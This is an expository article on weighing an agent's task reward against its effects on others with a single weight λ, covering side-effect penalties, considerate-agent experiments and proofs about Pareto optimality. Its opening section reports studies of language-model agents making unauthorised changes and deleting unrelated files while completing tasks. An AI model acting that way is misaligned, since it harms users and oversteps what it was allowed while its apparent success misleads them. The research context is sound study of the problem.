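# Weighing Task Reward Against Effects on Others With a Single Weight, and When This Reaches the Pareto Frontier

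## Two objectives, one weight and the Pareto frontier

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what an artificial agent does at each moment, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. If the reward covers only the assigned task, it leaves out the agent's effects on other people. One remedy is to add a second score for how others fare, multiplied by a weight that the designer picks. Changing this weight may not produce every possible compromise between the task and other people's interests, depending on the shape of the set of outcomes the agent can achieve.

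### What a task reward leaves out

The standard statement of the problem comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects (changes the agent causes that its task reward does not count) to be harmful on average, because they disturb surroundings that people may have arranged to their liking.

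Agents built on language models have the same gap. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation on office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, or 4.1% excluding deliberately ambiguous requests. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the name "harmful success" for when a coding agent finishes a benign job but deletes unrelated files along the way. The finished job may reassure the user that nothing went wrong.

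The side effects that matter are those that harm other people's interests, which economists call negative externalities. Telling the agent to change as little as possible would be a crude fix because, as Amodei and colleagues point out, nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) builds on this remark by adding to the agent's own reward a term for the returns that others can expect, with "caring coefficients" that set how much each part counts.

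The idea also has a history outside AI safety. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each member of a group as maximising its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others, following an altruism scale from psychology. At λ = 0 the member is selfish, and at λ = 1 it values the others' welfare as much as its own. The scale also includes negative values, for agents that gain from others' losses. A designer who wants a considerate agent doesn't need these, so λ is non-negative from here on.

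### From behaviour to a pair of numbers

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

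A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. A deterministic policy names one action per state. A stochastic policy may name several, with a probability for each. When the agent follows a policy it collects a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and its discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The transitions are random, and the policy may be too, so we compare policies by their expected return, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes.

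To account for other people, we give the agent two rewards at each step, one for the task and one for how others fare. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call the result a multi-objective Markov decision process and stress that it differs from an ordinary one only in that the reward is a list of numbers. Every policy π then has a task return T(π), which is its expected discounted total of task reward, and a social return S(π), which is the same total for the second reward. The pair (T(π), S(π)) is a point in the plane. The achievable set contains the points produced by all allowed policies, so it may be smaller if the designer forbids the agent to randomise.

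With a single return, one of any two policies is better or they tie. With two returns, one policy may do better on the task while another does better by other people, and comparing the returns is not enough to decide between them. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both returns and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. Anyone who wants more of both returns can discard the dominated policies. Choosing among the rest requires a judgement about how much task performance other people's welfare is worth, which λ is meant to express.

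### Three routes for a delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a small town and knows three routes. The short route runs through a school playground at break time. The parcel arrives early and the children have to scatter. The long route follows the ring road and bothers nobody, but the parcel arrives so late that the delivery earns nothing. The middle route skirts the playground and costs a few minutes. Written as (task return, social return), the routes are worth:

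- short: (10, 0)
- middle: (7, 7)
- long: (0, 10)

We assume for now that the robot must commit to one route and may not choose between routes at random, so its achievable set is just these three points.

With task return on the horizontal axis and social return on the vertical axis, the short route is at (10, 0), the long route at (0, 10) and the middle route at (7, 7). The straight line between the short and long routes passes through (5, 5), so the middle route lies beyond it, further from the origin. All three routes are Pareto-optimal because switching from any one to another lowers at least one return. For example, the middle route has 3 units less task return than the short route and 3 units less social return than the long one. A fourth route at (6, 5) would not be Pareto-optimal, because the middle route has higher returns of both kinds, and no one who cares about either return would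 have a reason to take the fourth.

### One weight, written two ways

The weighted sum turns the pair into a single score:

J(π) = T(π) + λS(π)

Researchers also call this linear scalarisation, because it combines several numbers into one (a scalar) by multiplying and adding. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, credits the method to a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. Much of its appeal is that a designer can use the combined reward with any ordinary single-objective algorithm and change nothing else. This works because, as Roijers and colleagues show, the sum can go inside the expectation. If the agent receives its task reward plus λ times its social reward at every step, its expected discounted total is exactly T + λS.

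At λ = 1 the short route scores 10 + 0 = 10, the middle route 7 + 7 = 14 and the long route 0 + 10 = 10, so the robot takes the middle route. In the drawing, points with the same score lie on a straight line that drops one unit for each unit to the right. As this line moves up and to the right, the last route it touches has the highest score. Here that is the middle route at (7, 7), and the other two lie below the line. Another value of λ changes the line's slope and may change which route it touches last.

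Many papers write the score with two weights that add up to 1:

wT(π) + (1 − w)S(π), with w between 0 and 1

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use this form for an agent that weighs its task against a rule of conduct. Nothing is lost by making the weights sum to 1, as Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, notes, since one can always rescale them. The same trick connects the two forms. If w is above zero, take it out as a common factor:

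wT + (1 − w)S = w × [T + ((1 − w)/w)S]

The factor w is positive and the same for every policy, so it does not change which policy scores highest. The expression in the bracket is the first form with λ = (1 − w)/w, or equivalently w = 1/(1 + λ). In the delivery example, λ = 1 corresponds to w = 0.5, which halves the scores to 5, 7 and 5 and keeps their order.

| w | λ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
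| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0 | no finite value |

Only the last row shows a real difference between the two forms. At w = 0 the agent ignores the task and maximises social return alone. No finite λ does this, because T always has a weight of 1. If the robot also has a route worth (3, 10), then at w = 0 it is indifferent between that route and the long one at (0, 10), although the new route dominates. With any finite λ, it prefers the new route to the long one. Both forms have the same weakness at the opposite end, where λ = 0 or w = 1, because a route worth (10, 4) ties with the short route at (10, 0).

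Equal steps in w also produce very unequal steps in λ. Moving w from 0.5 to 0.4 raises λ by 0.5, while moving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises λ by 5. An experiment that tries evenly spaced values of w therefore tests many values of λ near zero and very few large ones.

All this assumes an agent that maximises its score. The agent in Brennan and colleagues picks each action with a probability that rises with its score (the softmax rule), so the overall size of the scores matters as well as the ratio of the weights. With the sharpness parameter set to 1, softmax gives the middle of the three routes a probability of about 96% when the scores are 10, 14 and 10, but about 79% when they are halved to 5, 7 and 5. The equivalence holds only if one rescales the sharpness along with the weights.

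### Which outcomes, and how much control

A Pareto-optimal outcome is supported if it maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights, and unsupported otherwise. Bachtler warns that several conflicting definitions of these terms are in use. All three delivery routes are supported, because the short route maximises the sum at λ = 0, the middle one at λ = 1, and the long one when λ is large enough.

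The two notions do not always agree, even though all three routes are supported. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with two minerals and three possible sites. Two sites each have only one of the minerals, a different one at each, and the third has some of both but less overall. The owner may well prefer the third site, for instance because it serves clients with different interests, but there may be no pair of prices for the two minerals that makes it the most valuable. So the first question about λ is which points on the frontier some value of it can select.

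A weighted sum of two rewards could miss the compromise a designer wants even if some other scalar reward would produce it. This is consistent with Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of a single scalar reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. The hypothesis lets the designer choose any scalar reward, whereas a weighted sum only combines two rewards that have already been specified, using one fixed weight.

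The second question is whether adjusting λ gives usable control. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power system whose operators want to double average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. Food-delivery data in Ceyhan show how uneven this relation can be. The planner assigns couriers to orders and minimises a weighted sum of delivery delay, pickup delay and the time spent on pickups. On one batch of past orders, equal weights produced a delivery delay of 368 minutes. Weighting delivery delay eight times as heavily as each of the others reduced it to 288 minutes. Raising the multiple to eighteen reduced it only to 285, while the time spent on pickups rose by 35 minutes.

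Nobody could have predicted those figures from the weights. Setting weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which, as Roijers and colleagues observe, can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. For λ to be a usable control over how much an agent attends to its side effects, a designer would need to predict roughly what changing λ will do, and would want the same value to have a similar effect across tasks.

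## Measuring effects on others and giving them a weight

The delivery robot example gave the social return of each of the three routes. In practice, someone has to define how social return is measured, including whose welfare counts and whether the agent is rewarded for improving it or only penalized for damaging it. These decisions matter as much as λ does. Depending on the definition, an agent with the same λ can go out of its way to help strangers or avoid changing anything around it.

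### The considerate reward, term by term

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues spell such a measure out in detail. In their basic setting one agent learns, while everyone else follows a fixed policy and acts only after the learner has finished. In the 2022 conference version of their paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of university students who share a kitchen: the agent cooks and leaves, and then somebody else comes in. The learner stops when it reaches a terminal state, which it can never leave and which brings no further reward. When action a takes it from state s to state s′, it receives

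α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′), if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and F(s′) measures how well others can expect to do if the agent leaves the world in state s′. Only the ratio of the caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ matters, as with w and 1 − w, so λ = α₂/α₁.

F comes from value functions. A value function V gives, for each state, the return that some agent can expect if it starts there. The learner may not know who comes next or what they want, so it works with a finite list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. Two entries on the list may belong to two different people, or they may be two guesses about the same person. In the standard version F is the average:

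F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Suppose that one of two students will cook next, with equal probability, and that each step gives them a reward of −1. If the agent washes the pan, either student needs 10 steps. If it leaves the pan dirty, the student who wants the pan needs 16 steps and the other still needs 10. F is then −10 with a clean pan and −13 with a dirty one. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the agent will take up to 3 extra steps to wash the pan.

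Because F arrives only at the end and is often negative, the agent may do better by never finishing. Take γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and F = −100. Finishing on the next step gives a return of −1 − 90 = −91, while pacing up and down forever gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if γ = 1, every step has a negative reward and at least one policy is certain to finish. An agent that might never finish then has an expected return of minus infinity, so any policy that is certain to finish beats it. Their experiments all use γ = 1.

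### Paying for help or only charging for harm

With the average, the agent gains whenever others can expect to do better, whether because it avoided harming them or because it helped them. In one kitchen test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent took an extra step to switch on an oven it did not need, which saved the next cook two steps of preheating. A designer who only wants to prevent damage may not want this, and some other versions of the social term treat help differently.

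| Version | Social term | Does active help pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | Yes |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) on the list | Only if it raises the lowest value |
| Losses only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state | No |
| One coefficient per agent | Σ αᵢ · (expected value of s′ to agent i) | Yes, for agents with αᵢ above zero |
| Worst-off agent | The lowest αᵢ · (expected value of s′ to agent i) | Only if it raises the lowest term |
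| Agents acting at once | Σ αᵢ · (expected reward of agent i), at every step | Yes, for agents with αᵢ above zero |

The losses-only version caps each value at its starting level. The agent gains nothing for leaving somebody better off, and if it leaves them worse off, it loses the difference. A favour to one person therefore cannot make up for harm to another, as it can with the average. The agent can still cause damage and then do just enough good to restore the same person's prospects. The two versions that take a minimum give priority to whoever does worst, but only within the social term, which the agent still adds to its task reward. Each social term depends only on the current step or the final state, which matters for whether the achievable set is convex.

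Three of the versions lead to different behavior in an example with a doll. Six agents enter a grid one at a time, each from its own entrance. Each wants to play with the doll and leave, and each step reduces its reward by 1. The first agent has α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and λ is 10 in all three versions. With no social term, the first agent takes the doll away when it leaves. With the average, its best policy is to put the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. With losses only, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would hurt agent 6.

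### Returning the key in Craft World

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues modelled Craft World on the video game Minecraft. It is a gridworld, a board of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. To make a box, an agent has to collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory. The factory needs a key. There is only one, and an agent can put it down in only two places. Each step lowers an agent's reward by 1, and an agent may not leave before making a box.

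In the sequential experiment, two agents enter through the same door, one after the other, and each has to make a box. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second cannot finish. The first can return the key and also bring extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second, although leaving the wood lowers its own reward by a further 12. The second agent had already learned a policy based only on its own reward. The first then learned with the average version of the social term, once for each of 700 values of α₂ between 0 and 7.

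At α₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key. Just above zero, it dropped the key off on its way out, which took away little or none of its own reward and helped the second agent enormously. At higher values, it carried materials to the factory and left the key near the entrance. The two agents' average reward was falling at that point, because the second agent could have done that work itself and lost no more reward than the first did.

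This decline follows from the weighted sum. At λ = 1 the sum is the two returns added together, so the best policy has the highest total possible. Above 1, the agent will give up more than one unit of its own reward to save the other agent one unit.

The simultaneous experiment puts both agents in the grid together, and the social term uses rewards in place of value functions. The second agent still follows a fixed policy, so the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The second agent goes for the key first, then the hammer and the wood, and returns the key after making its box. If the key has gone, it collects the rest and waits at the drop-off point near the exit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues removed the option of carrying extra materials to keep the problem small. With α₁ = 1, the learner settled on one of three policies, depending on α₂:

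| What the learner does | Its return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The −123 includes a charge of 100 because the second agent never makes its box. We can find the threshold weights, the values of λ at which the best policy changes, by setting the weighted sums of two policies equal. For leaving with the key and returning it:

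−24 − 123λ = −25 − 33λ, so 90λ = 1 and λ = 1/90, or about 0.011

For returning the key and letting the other agent go first:

−25 − 33λ = −33 − 25λ, so 8λ = 8 and λ = 1

The remaining pair ties at λ = 9/98, or about 0.09, but returning the key beats both of them there, so this tie never affects the learner's behaviour. The first threshold is tiny because a single extra step saves the second agent 90. It also depends on the designers' choice of a charge of 100; a charge of 200 would move it to 1/190. At the second threshold, the learner gives up 8 units to save the other agent 8, so the total stays the same and λ determines only which of them waits.

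### Caring more about one person than another

With a separate coefficient for each person, the agent can harm one person for the sake of another. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show this with three agents walking to the same exit. An agent loses 1 for each step it takes. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 if someone walks through it. Agent 1, the learner, gives agent 3 the same weight as itself (α₁ = α₃ = 1).

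Agent 1 walks through the garden when α₂ = 0 and goes around it when α₂ = 1. When α₂ = 10, it also builds a fence, incurring a penalty of 50, and agent 3 then has to take the long way too.

This does not serve the group. Suppose the fence prevents one crossing, by agent 3, and the detour adds d steps to agent 3's path. Agent 1 counts the benefit to agent 2 as 10 × 20 = 200 and the total loss as 50 + d, so it builds the fence. With equal weights, the benefit would be 20, so the fence leaves the three agents worse off by 30 + d in total. Agent 1 builds the fence once α₂ exceeds (50 + d)/20, which is above 2.5.

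One λ can still scale the whole social term in a case like this, but people's relative weights are set within that term. Someone who knows only that λ = 1 cannot tell that agent 2 counts ten times as much as agent 3.

### Counting options instead of welfare

The social term can also measure what people can still do. In a mail-room example by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent fetches a parcel and then must leave the only key in one of three places. Of the five people who might need the key next, two can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2 and all five can enter a common area farther away. F is the probability that the next person can get the key. The agent chose Room 1 at α₂ = 1, Room 2 at α₂ = 5 and the common area at α₂ = 25.

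They suggest reading α₂ as a budget for how much reward the agent will give up. Raising access from 40% to 80% is worth 0.4 of a step at α₂ = 1 and 2 steps at α₂ = 5. α₂ is easier to interpret than most weights because F always lies between 0 and 1.

Older methods apply the same idea to the agent's own options, so the designer doesn't have to model anyone else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at every step

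r − β · d(s, b)

where s is the state the agent has reached, b is a baseline state to compare it with and d measures the deviation between them. β does the job of λ, and −d takes the place of the social measure. Since −d is at best zero, helping never pays.

One choice of the measure d is relative reachability, the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each state of the world. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. A simple penalty for irreversible actions would be the same in both cases.

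The choice of baseline b can also create bad incentives. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If b is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. If b is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing all along, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has an incentive to collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken by default. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and by projecting the consequences forward to catch delayed damage.

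Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most penalties of this kind in one general form, the specified reward minus λ times a deviation from a baseline. Attainable utility preservation fits this form, but it measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals rather than its ability to reach states. It uses the absolute size of the change, so the agent loses reward for becoming either more or less capable. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a dangerous baseline for an agent driving a car on a highway. They also expect trouble where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, because a high λ then stops the agent from acting at all and a low one may allow real damage.

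In a later method, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward equal to β times the agent's expected success at a randomly drawn future task, which starts from wherever the current one left off. This reward alone brings back the incentive to grab the sushi, so they give credit for a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have achieved it after following a default, such as doing nothing during the current task.

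In gridworlds small enough for exact calculation, this agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. When a neural network estimated the future values, the agent caused about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. For the exact agents, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β they tried that still let the agent earn its full task reward. This gives the task priority, so the choice of β is no longer based on a judgment about how much damage the task is worth.

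An agent that protects only its own options can still harm people who differ from it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared a considerate agent, which used their average version, with a self-regarding agent, which used its own value functions as the future-task method does. When the next cook had the same abilities, both agents took the extra step of closing the fridge. When the next cook had an allergy, the self-regarding agent cleaned the kitchen in the ordinary way and the next cook could not use it, while the considerate agent spent two steps disinfecting it. A tall self-regarding agent also put the salt on the top shelf, where the shorter cook took longer to get it. The scenarios were designed to separate the methods, so the results show that this difference can arise but are little evidence of how often it would.

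### Weights from the study of people

Besides the altruism scale, psychology has supplied a model called social value orientation. It describes a person's attitude as an angle φ, and the person maximises

cos φ · (own outcome) + sin φ · (average outcome of the others)

Dividing by cos φ gives the person's own outcome plus tan φ times the others' outcome, so λ = tan φ. The person is selfish at 0°, where λ is 0, and weights both outcomes equally at 45°, where λ is 1. Equal steps in the angle again produce very unequal steps in λ, which rises by 1 over the first 45° and by another 4.7 over the next 35°.

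The altruism parameter of Villin and Dimitrakakis is already a λ, applied to the average reward of the others. An agent with λ = 1 in a group of five therefore gives each other member a quarter of the weight it gives itself, and it needs λ = 4 to count everyone equally. If all members of a group of n have λ = n − 1, they all maximise the group's total reward. At λ = −1, an agent values harming others as much as its own welfare, and if all members have this value, the rewards they maximise add up to zero and the game is purely competitive. The experiments allow values from −5 to 5. Because this formula averages over the others, λ = 1 means something different here than in a formula that sums over them, like the one for Craft World with several agents.

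### When the agent cannot see what others want

So far, the designer has given the agent other people's rewards or value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic ones. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that a policy based on wrong estimates may seem to protect people when it does not.

Inferring what people want from their behaviour is hard. For example, a cook who passes an onion to a colleague may enjoy passing onions or may care about the colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under their model's assumptions, observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to determine its altruism exactly and its own rewards up to a constant. Intuitively, changing who an agent is with changes the part of its behaviour that comes from caring about others.

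They tested the idea on three simulated chefs, inspired by the video game Overcooked, who worked in pairs and were all selfish or slightly hostile. They estimated each chef's own rewards from 1,000 recordings, then replaced one chef with an artificial partner whose λ they could set. With recordings of all three pairs, the other chef's return rose with λ almost exactly as it did with a partner that knew the true rewards. With an existing inference method and recordings of only one pair, raising λ did not help the other chef and sometimes hurt it, because λ was multiplying something other than that chef's actual rewards.

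*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a simpler approach. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but never their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies that predictor to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates go into an ordinary social term.

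One of the games, Escape Room, has five agents. If at least three pull a lever together, losing 1 each, a door opens and everyone standing at it earns 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. When two agents are already pulling and two are at the door, the fifth agent loses 1 by pulling but raises the average return of the other four by 20/4 = 5. In a plain weighted sum, any weight above 0.2 on that average would make pulling worthwhile. Agents without a social term never learned to pull. The best agents using estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents given the true rewards.

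Mohamed and colleagues also compared two places to put the social term. It can go into the reward, or into the score that determines how strongly training reinforces each action. In the second place, their version of social value orientation keeps the agent's own score at full weight and adds the social term, multiplied by a strength α, on top. The effective λ is then

α sin φ / (1 + α cos φ)

which stays below tan φ however large α becomes. At 45° and α = 1 it is only 0.41. They blame this ceiling for its weaker results compared with a purely benevolent term, which simply adds the others' average outcome. A designer who set φ to 45° and expected equal concern would not get it.

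In another game, Clean Up, apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. The most productive group used the benevolent term with true rewards and ate 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing, and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents in another group used estimated rewards, looked ahead to what others were likely to earn, and had a penalty for being ahead of or behind the rest (inequity aversion). They ate about 12% fewer apples but shared both the food and the work almost equally. A social term that only averages the others' returns does not capture this difference in fairness.

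In a third game, where agents had to leave some apples on the trees so that more would grow, agents given others' true rewards produced more than agents that estimated them. Estimating by self-comparison also cannot put a value on events that never affect the agent's own reward, which include many of the harms a robot can do to people. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each game and group size, so the method removes the need to see others' rewards, but someone still has to choose λ.

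### Calibrating the weight on human data

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure the weight instead of tuning it. They used public data on 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a partner as well. In other rounds the partner chose for both. Every few rounds the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah defined guilt as how much further a participant's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice, and they estimated it at 1.118.

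They then trained two artificial agents on a similar lottery. The agent that chooses receives its own payoff minus w times the partner's shortfall, which is how far the partner's payoff from a risky choice falls below the lottery's average. A lucky result for the partner adds nothing to the agent's reward, so this is another measure that only penalizes harm.

| Guilt weight w | Share of safe choices |
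|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| Human participants | 48.4% |

The calibrated weight came closest to human behaviour, but the calibration is very weak, so the close match may well be a coincidence. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −13 to 16. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that it is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each condition only once, so chance could account for some of the gap between w = 1 and w = 1.118. The units don't match either, because the regression measures happiness points per bad outcome while w multiplies a shortfall in payoff, and the data don't show that one happiness point should convert into one unit of payoff.

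## What maximising a weighted sum guarantees

The agent looks for the policy with the highest T + λS, whether a designer tunes λ by hand or estimates it from human data. Some facts about that policy hold for any achievable set, while others require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. All of them assume that a highest score exists, as it always does with finitely many policies, and that the agent finds a policy that achieves it.

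### Positive weights

If λ is above zero, every policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. To see why, suppose that π has the highest score and that some policy ρ dominates it. Then T(ρ) ≥ T(π) and S(ρ) ≥ S(π), and at least one of these is strict. Multiply the second inequality by λ and add it to the first:

T(ρ) + λS(ρ) > T(π) + λS(π)

Both returns have a positive weight, so a policy that raised one return without lowering the other would have a strictly higher score than π. This contradicts the assumption that π has the highest score.

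The proof does not use the shape of the achievable set, so the result holds for three delivery routes and for a continuous range of outcomes. No positive λ will make the robot take a route worth (6, 5) when one worth (7, 7) is available. But the guarantee covers only the two returns as the designer has defined them. If S leaves out the people who live along the route, the robot may still disturb them for no benefit.

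The same policy also has the highest task return among all policies that treat others at least as well. If S(ρ) ≥ S(π), then since π has the top score,

T(ρ) ≤ T(π) − λ(S(ρ) − S(π)) ≤ T(π)

The middle route, for example, earns the most of any route with a social return of 7 or more. In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, Everett (1963) used weights in this way to solve problems with limits on resources. He called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution, but it may not find one for every problem.

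### Ties when one weight is zero

The proof fails at λ = 0 because a gain in social return no longer raises the score. The short route, worth (10, 0), therefore ties with a route worth (10, 4), such as an equally fast path along the playground fence.

The route at (10, 0) is then only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative is strictly better on both returns. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with five actions and two rewards. Two actions share the highest first reward, 0.8, but their second rewards are 0.7 and 0.2. Both are weakly Pareto-optimal, but only the one with a second reward of 0.7 is Pareto-optimal.

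If one return has zero weight, maximising the weighted sum guarantees only weak Pareto-optimality in general. A policy that was strictly better on both returns would have a higher score, but one that was better only on the ignored return would not. If only one outcome has the top score, it is Pareto-optimal even with a zero weight, because any outcome that dominated it would also have the top score.

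A small positive λ breaks the tie. The four routes now score 10, 10 + 4λ, 7 + 7λ and 10λ, so for any λ between 0 and 1 the robot goes along the fence and earns the full 10 on its task. A range of weights like this always exists when there are finitely many outcomes. Let g be the gap between the best task return and the next best, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest social returns. If λ is positive and below g/D, an agent that gave up any task return would lose at least g and gain less than g in the weighted sum, so it uses λ only to choose among the policies that are already best at the task. In the example g/D = 3/10, which is a conservative bound because any positive λ below 1 works.

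### Convex sets and the supporting line

The converse, that every Pareto-optimal outcome has the highest score for some weight, fails for some achievable sets, as the mining company with three sites showed. It holds whenever the achievable set is convex, provided that we allow zero weights. Here each return has its own weight, and neither weight is negative and at least one is positive.

The outcomes that are better than a Pareto-optimal point P on both returns form a quarter-plane strictly above P and to its right. The agent can achieve none of these outcomes, so the quarter-plane and the achievable set do not overlap. Both regions are convex, so by a standard theorem of geometry a straight line can separate them. The line has to pass through P because P belongs to the achievable set and is the corner of the quarter-plane.

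The line cannot slope upwards to the right, because it would then cut into the quarter-plane, so it must slope downwards or be vertical or horizontal. These are exactly the lines of equal score for non-negative weights. The whole achievable set lies on the line or to its lower left, so no achievable point scores higher than P. Mathematicians call such a line a supporting line. Without convexity, the set could bulge out on both sides of P, and every line through P would cut through one of the bulges.

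The convexity condition can be weaker because only the upper right edge of the achievable set matters. The set can be enlarged to include every point that some achievable outcome matches or beats on both returns. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the theorem for sets that are convex after this enlargement. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proves that the added points leave the Pareto-optimal ones unchanged. The added points also don't raise the maximum weighted sum, since for each one some achievable outcome scores at least as high.

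For example, the quarter-circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is not convex, because a straight segment between two of its points leaves the curve, but the curve together with everything it dominates is convex. Every point on the curve therefore maximises the weighted sum for some weight. This can also happen in sets that don't meet the weaker condition. The three delivery routes don't meet it, since no route is at least as good in both coordinates as (8.5, 3.5), the point halfway between the short and middle routes, yet each route maximises the weighted sum for some λ. For agents, it matters a great deal whether they may choose actions at random, because Qiu and colleagues prove that the achievable set is then a convex polygon.

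### Frontier points that no positive weight reaches

Zero weights are a nuisance because of the ties, so it would be convenient to do without them. A disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0) shows why this is not always possible. Its rightmost point, (1, 0), is Pareto-optimal, because every other point has a lower task return. For a given λ, the point with the highest score is

(1, λ) / √(1 + λ²)

and its score is √(1 + λ²). The point (1, 0) scores only 1, which is less for every positive λ. It wins at λ = 0 and at no other weight.

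The circle is vertical at (1, 0), so the first small gains in social return require giving up almost no task return. At λ = 0.1 the agent moves to about (0.995, 0.0995), gaining 20 units of social return for every unit of task return it gives up. At λ = 0.01 the ratio is 200 to 1, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

*Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (Geoffrion, 1967), a RAND memorandum that became a journal article in 1968, introduced a stricter notion of Pareto-optimality to exclude points of this kind. It defines a point as properly efficient if it is Pareto-optimal and its gain-to-loss ratios have an upper bound. With two returns, this means that there is some number M such that no alternative gains more than M units of either return for each unit it loses of the other. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) equivalently describes the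 properly efficient points for two objectives as those where the slope of the frontier is neither zero nor infinite.

Every maximiser with positive weights is properly efficient, whatever the shape of the set of achievable returns. Suppose π maximises T + λS, and an alternative gains s units of social return but loses t units of task return. The alternative cannot score higher than π, so λs ≤ t, and the ratio of gain to loss, s/t, is at most 1/λ. If the alternative instead gains task return and loses social return, the ratio of gain to loss is at most λ. The larger of λ and 1/λ therefore serves as the bound M that proper efficiency requires.

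For a convex achievable set, Geoffrion also proves the converse, so positive weights reach exactly the properly efficient points. To prove this for two returns, let π be properly efficient with ceiling M. No policy can improve on π in both S and S + MT, because it would have a higher social return than π and either dominate π or gain more than M units of social return per unit of task return lost.

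Plotting S against S + MT only stretches and slants the original picture, so the new set is convex as well, and the supporting-line argument applies to it. After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, π maximises

(1 − a)S + a(S + MT) = S + aMT

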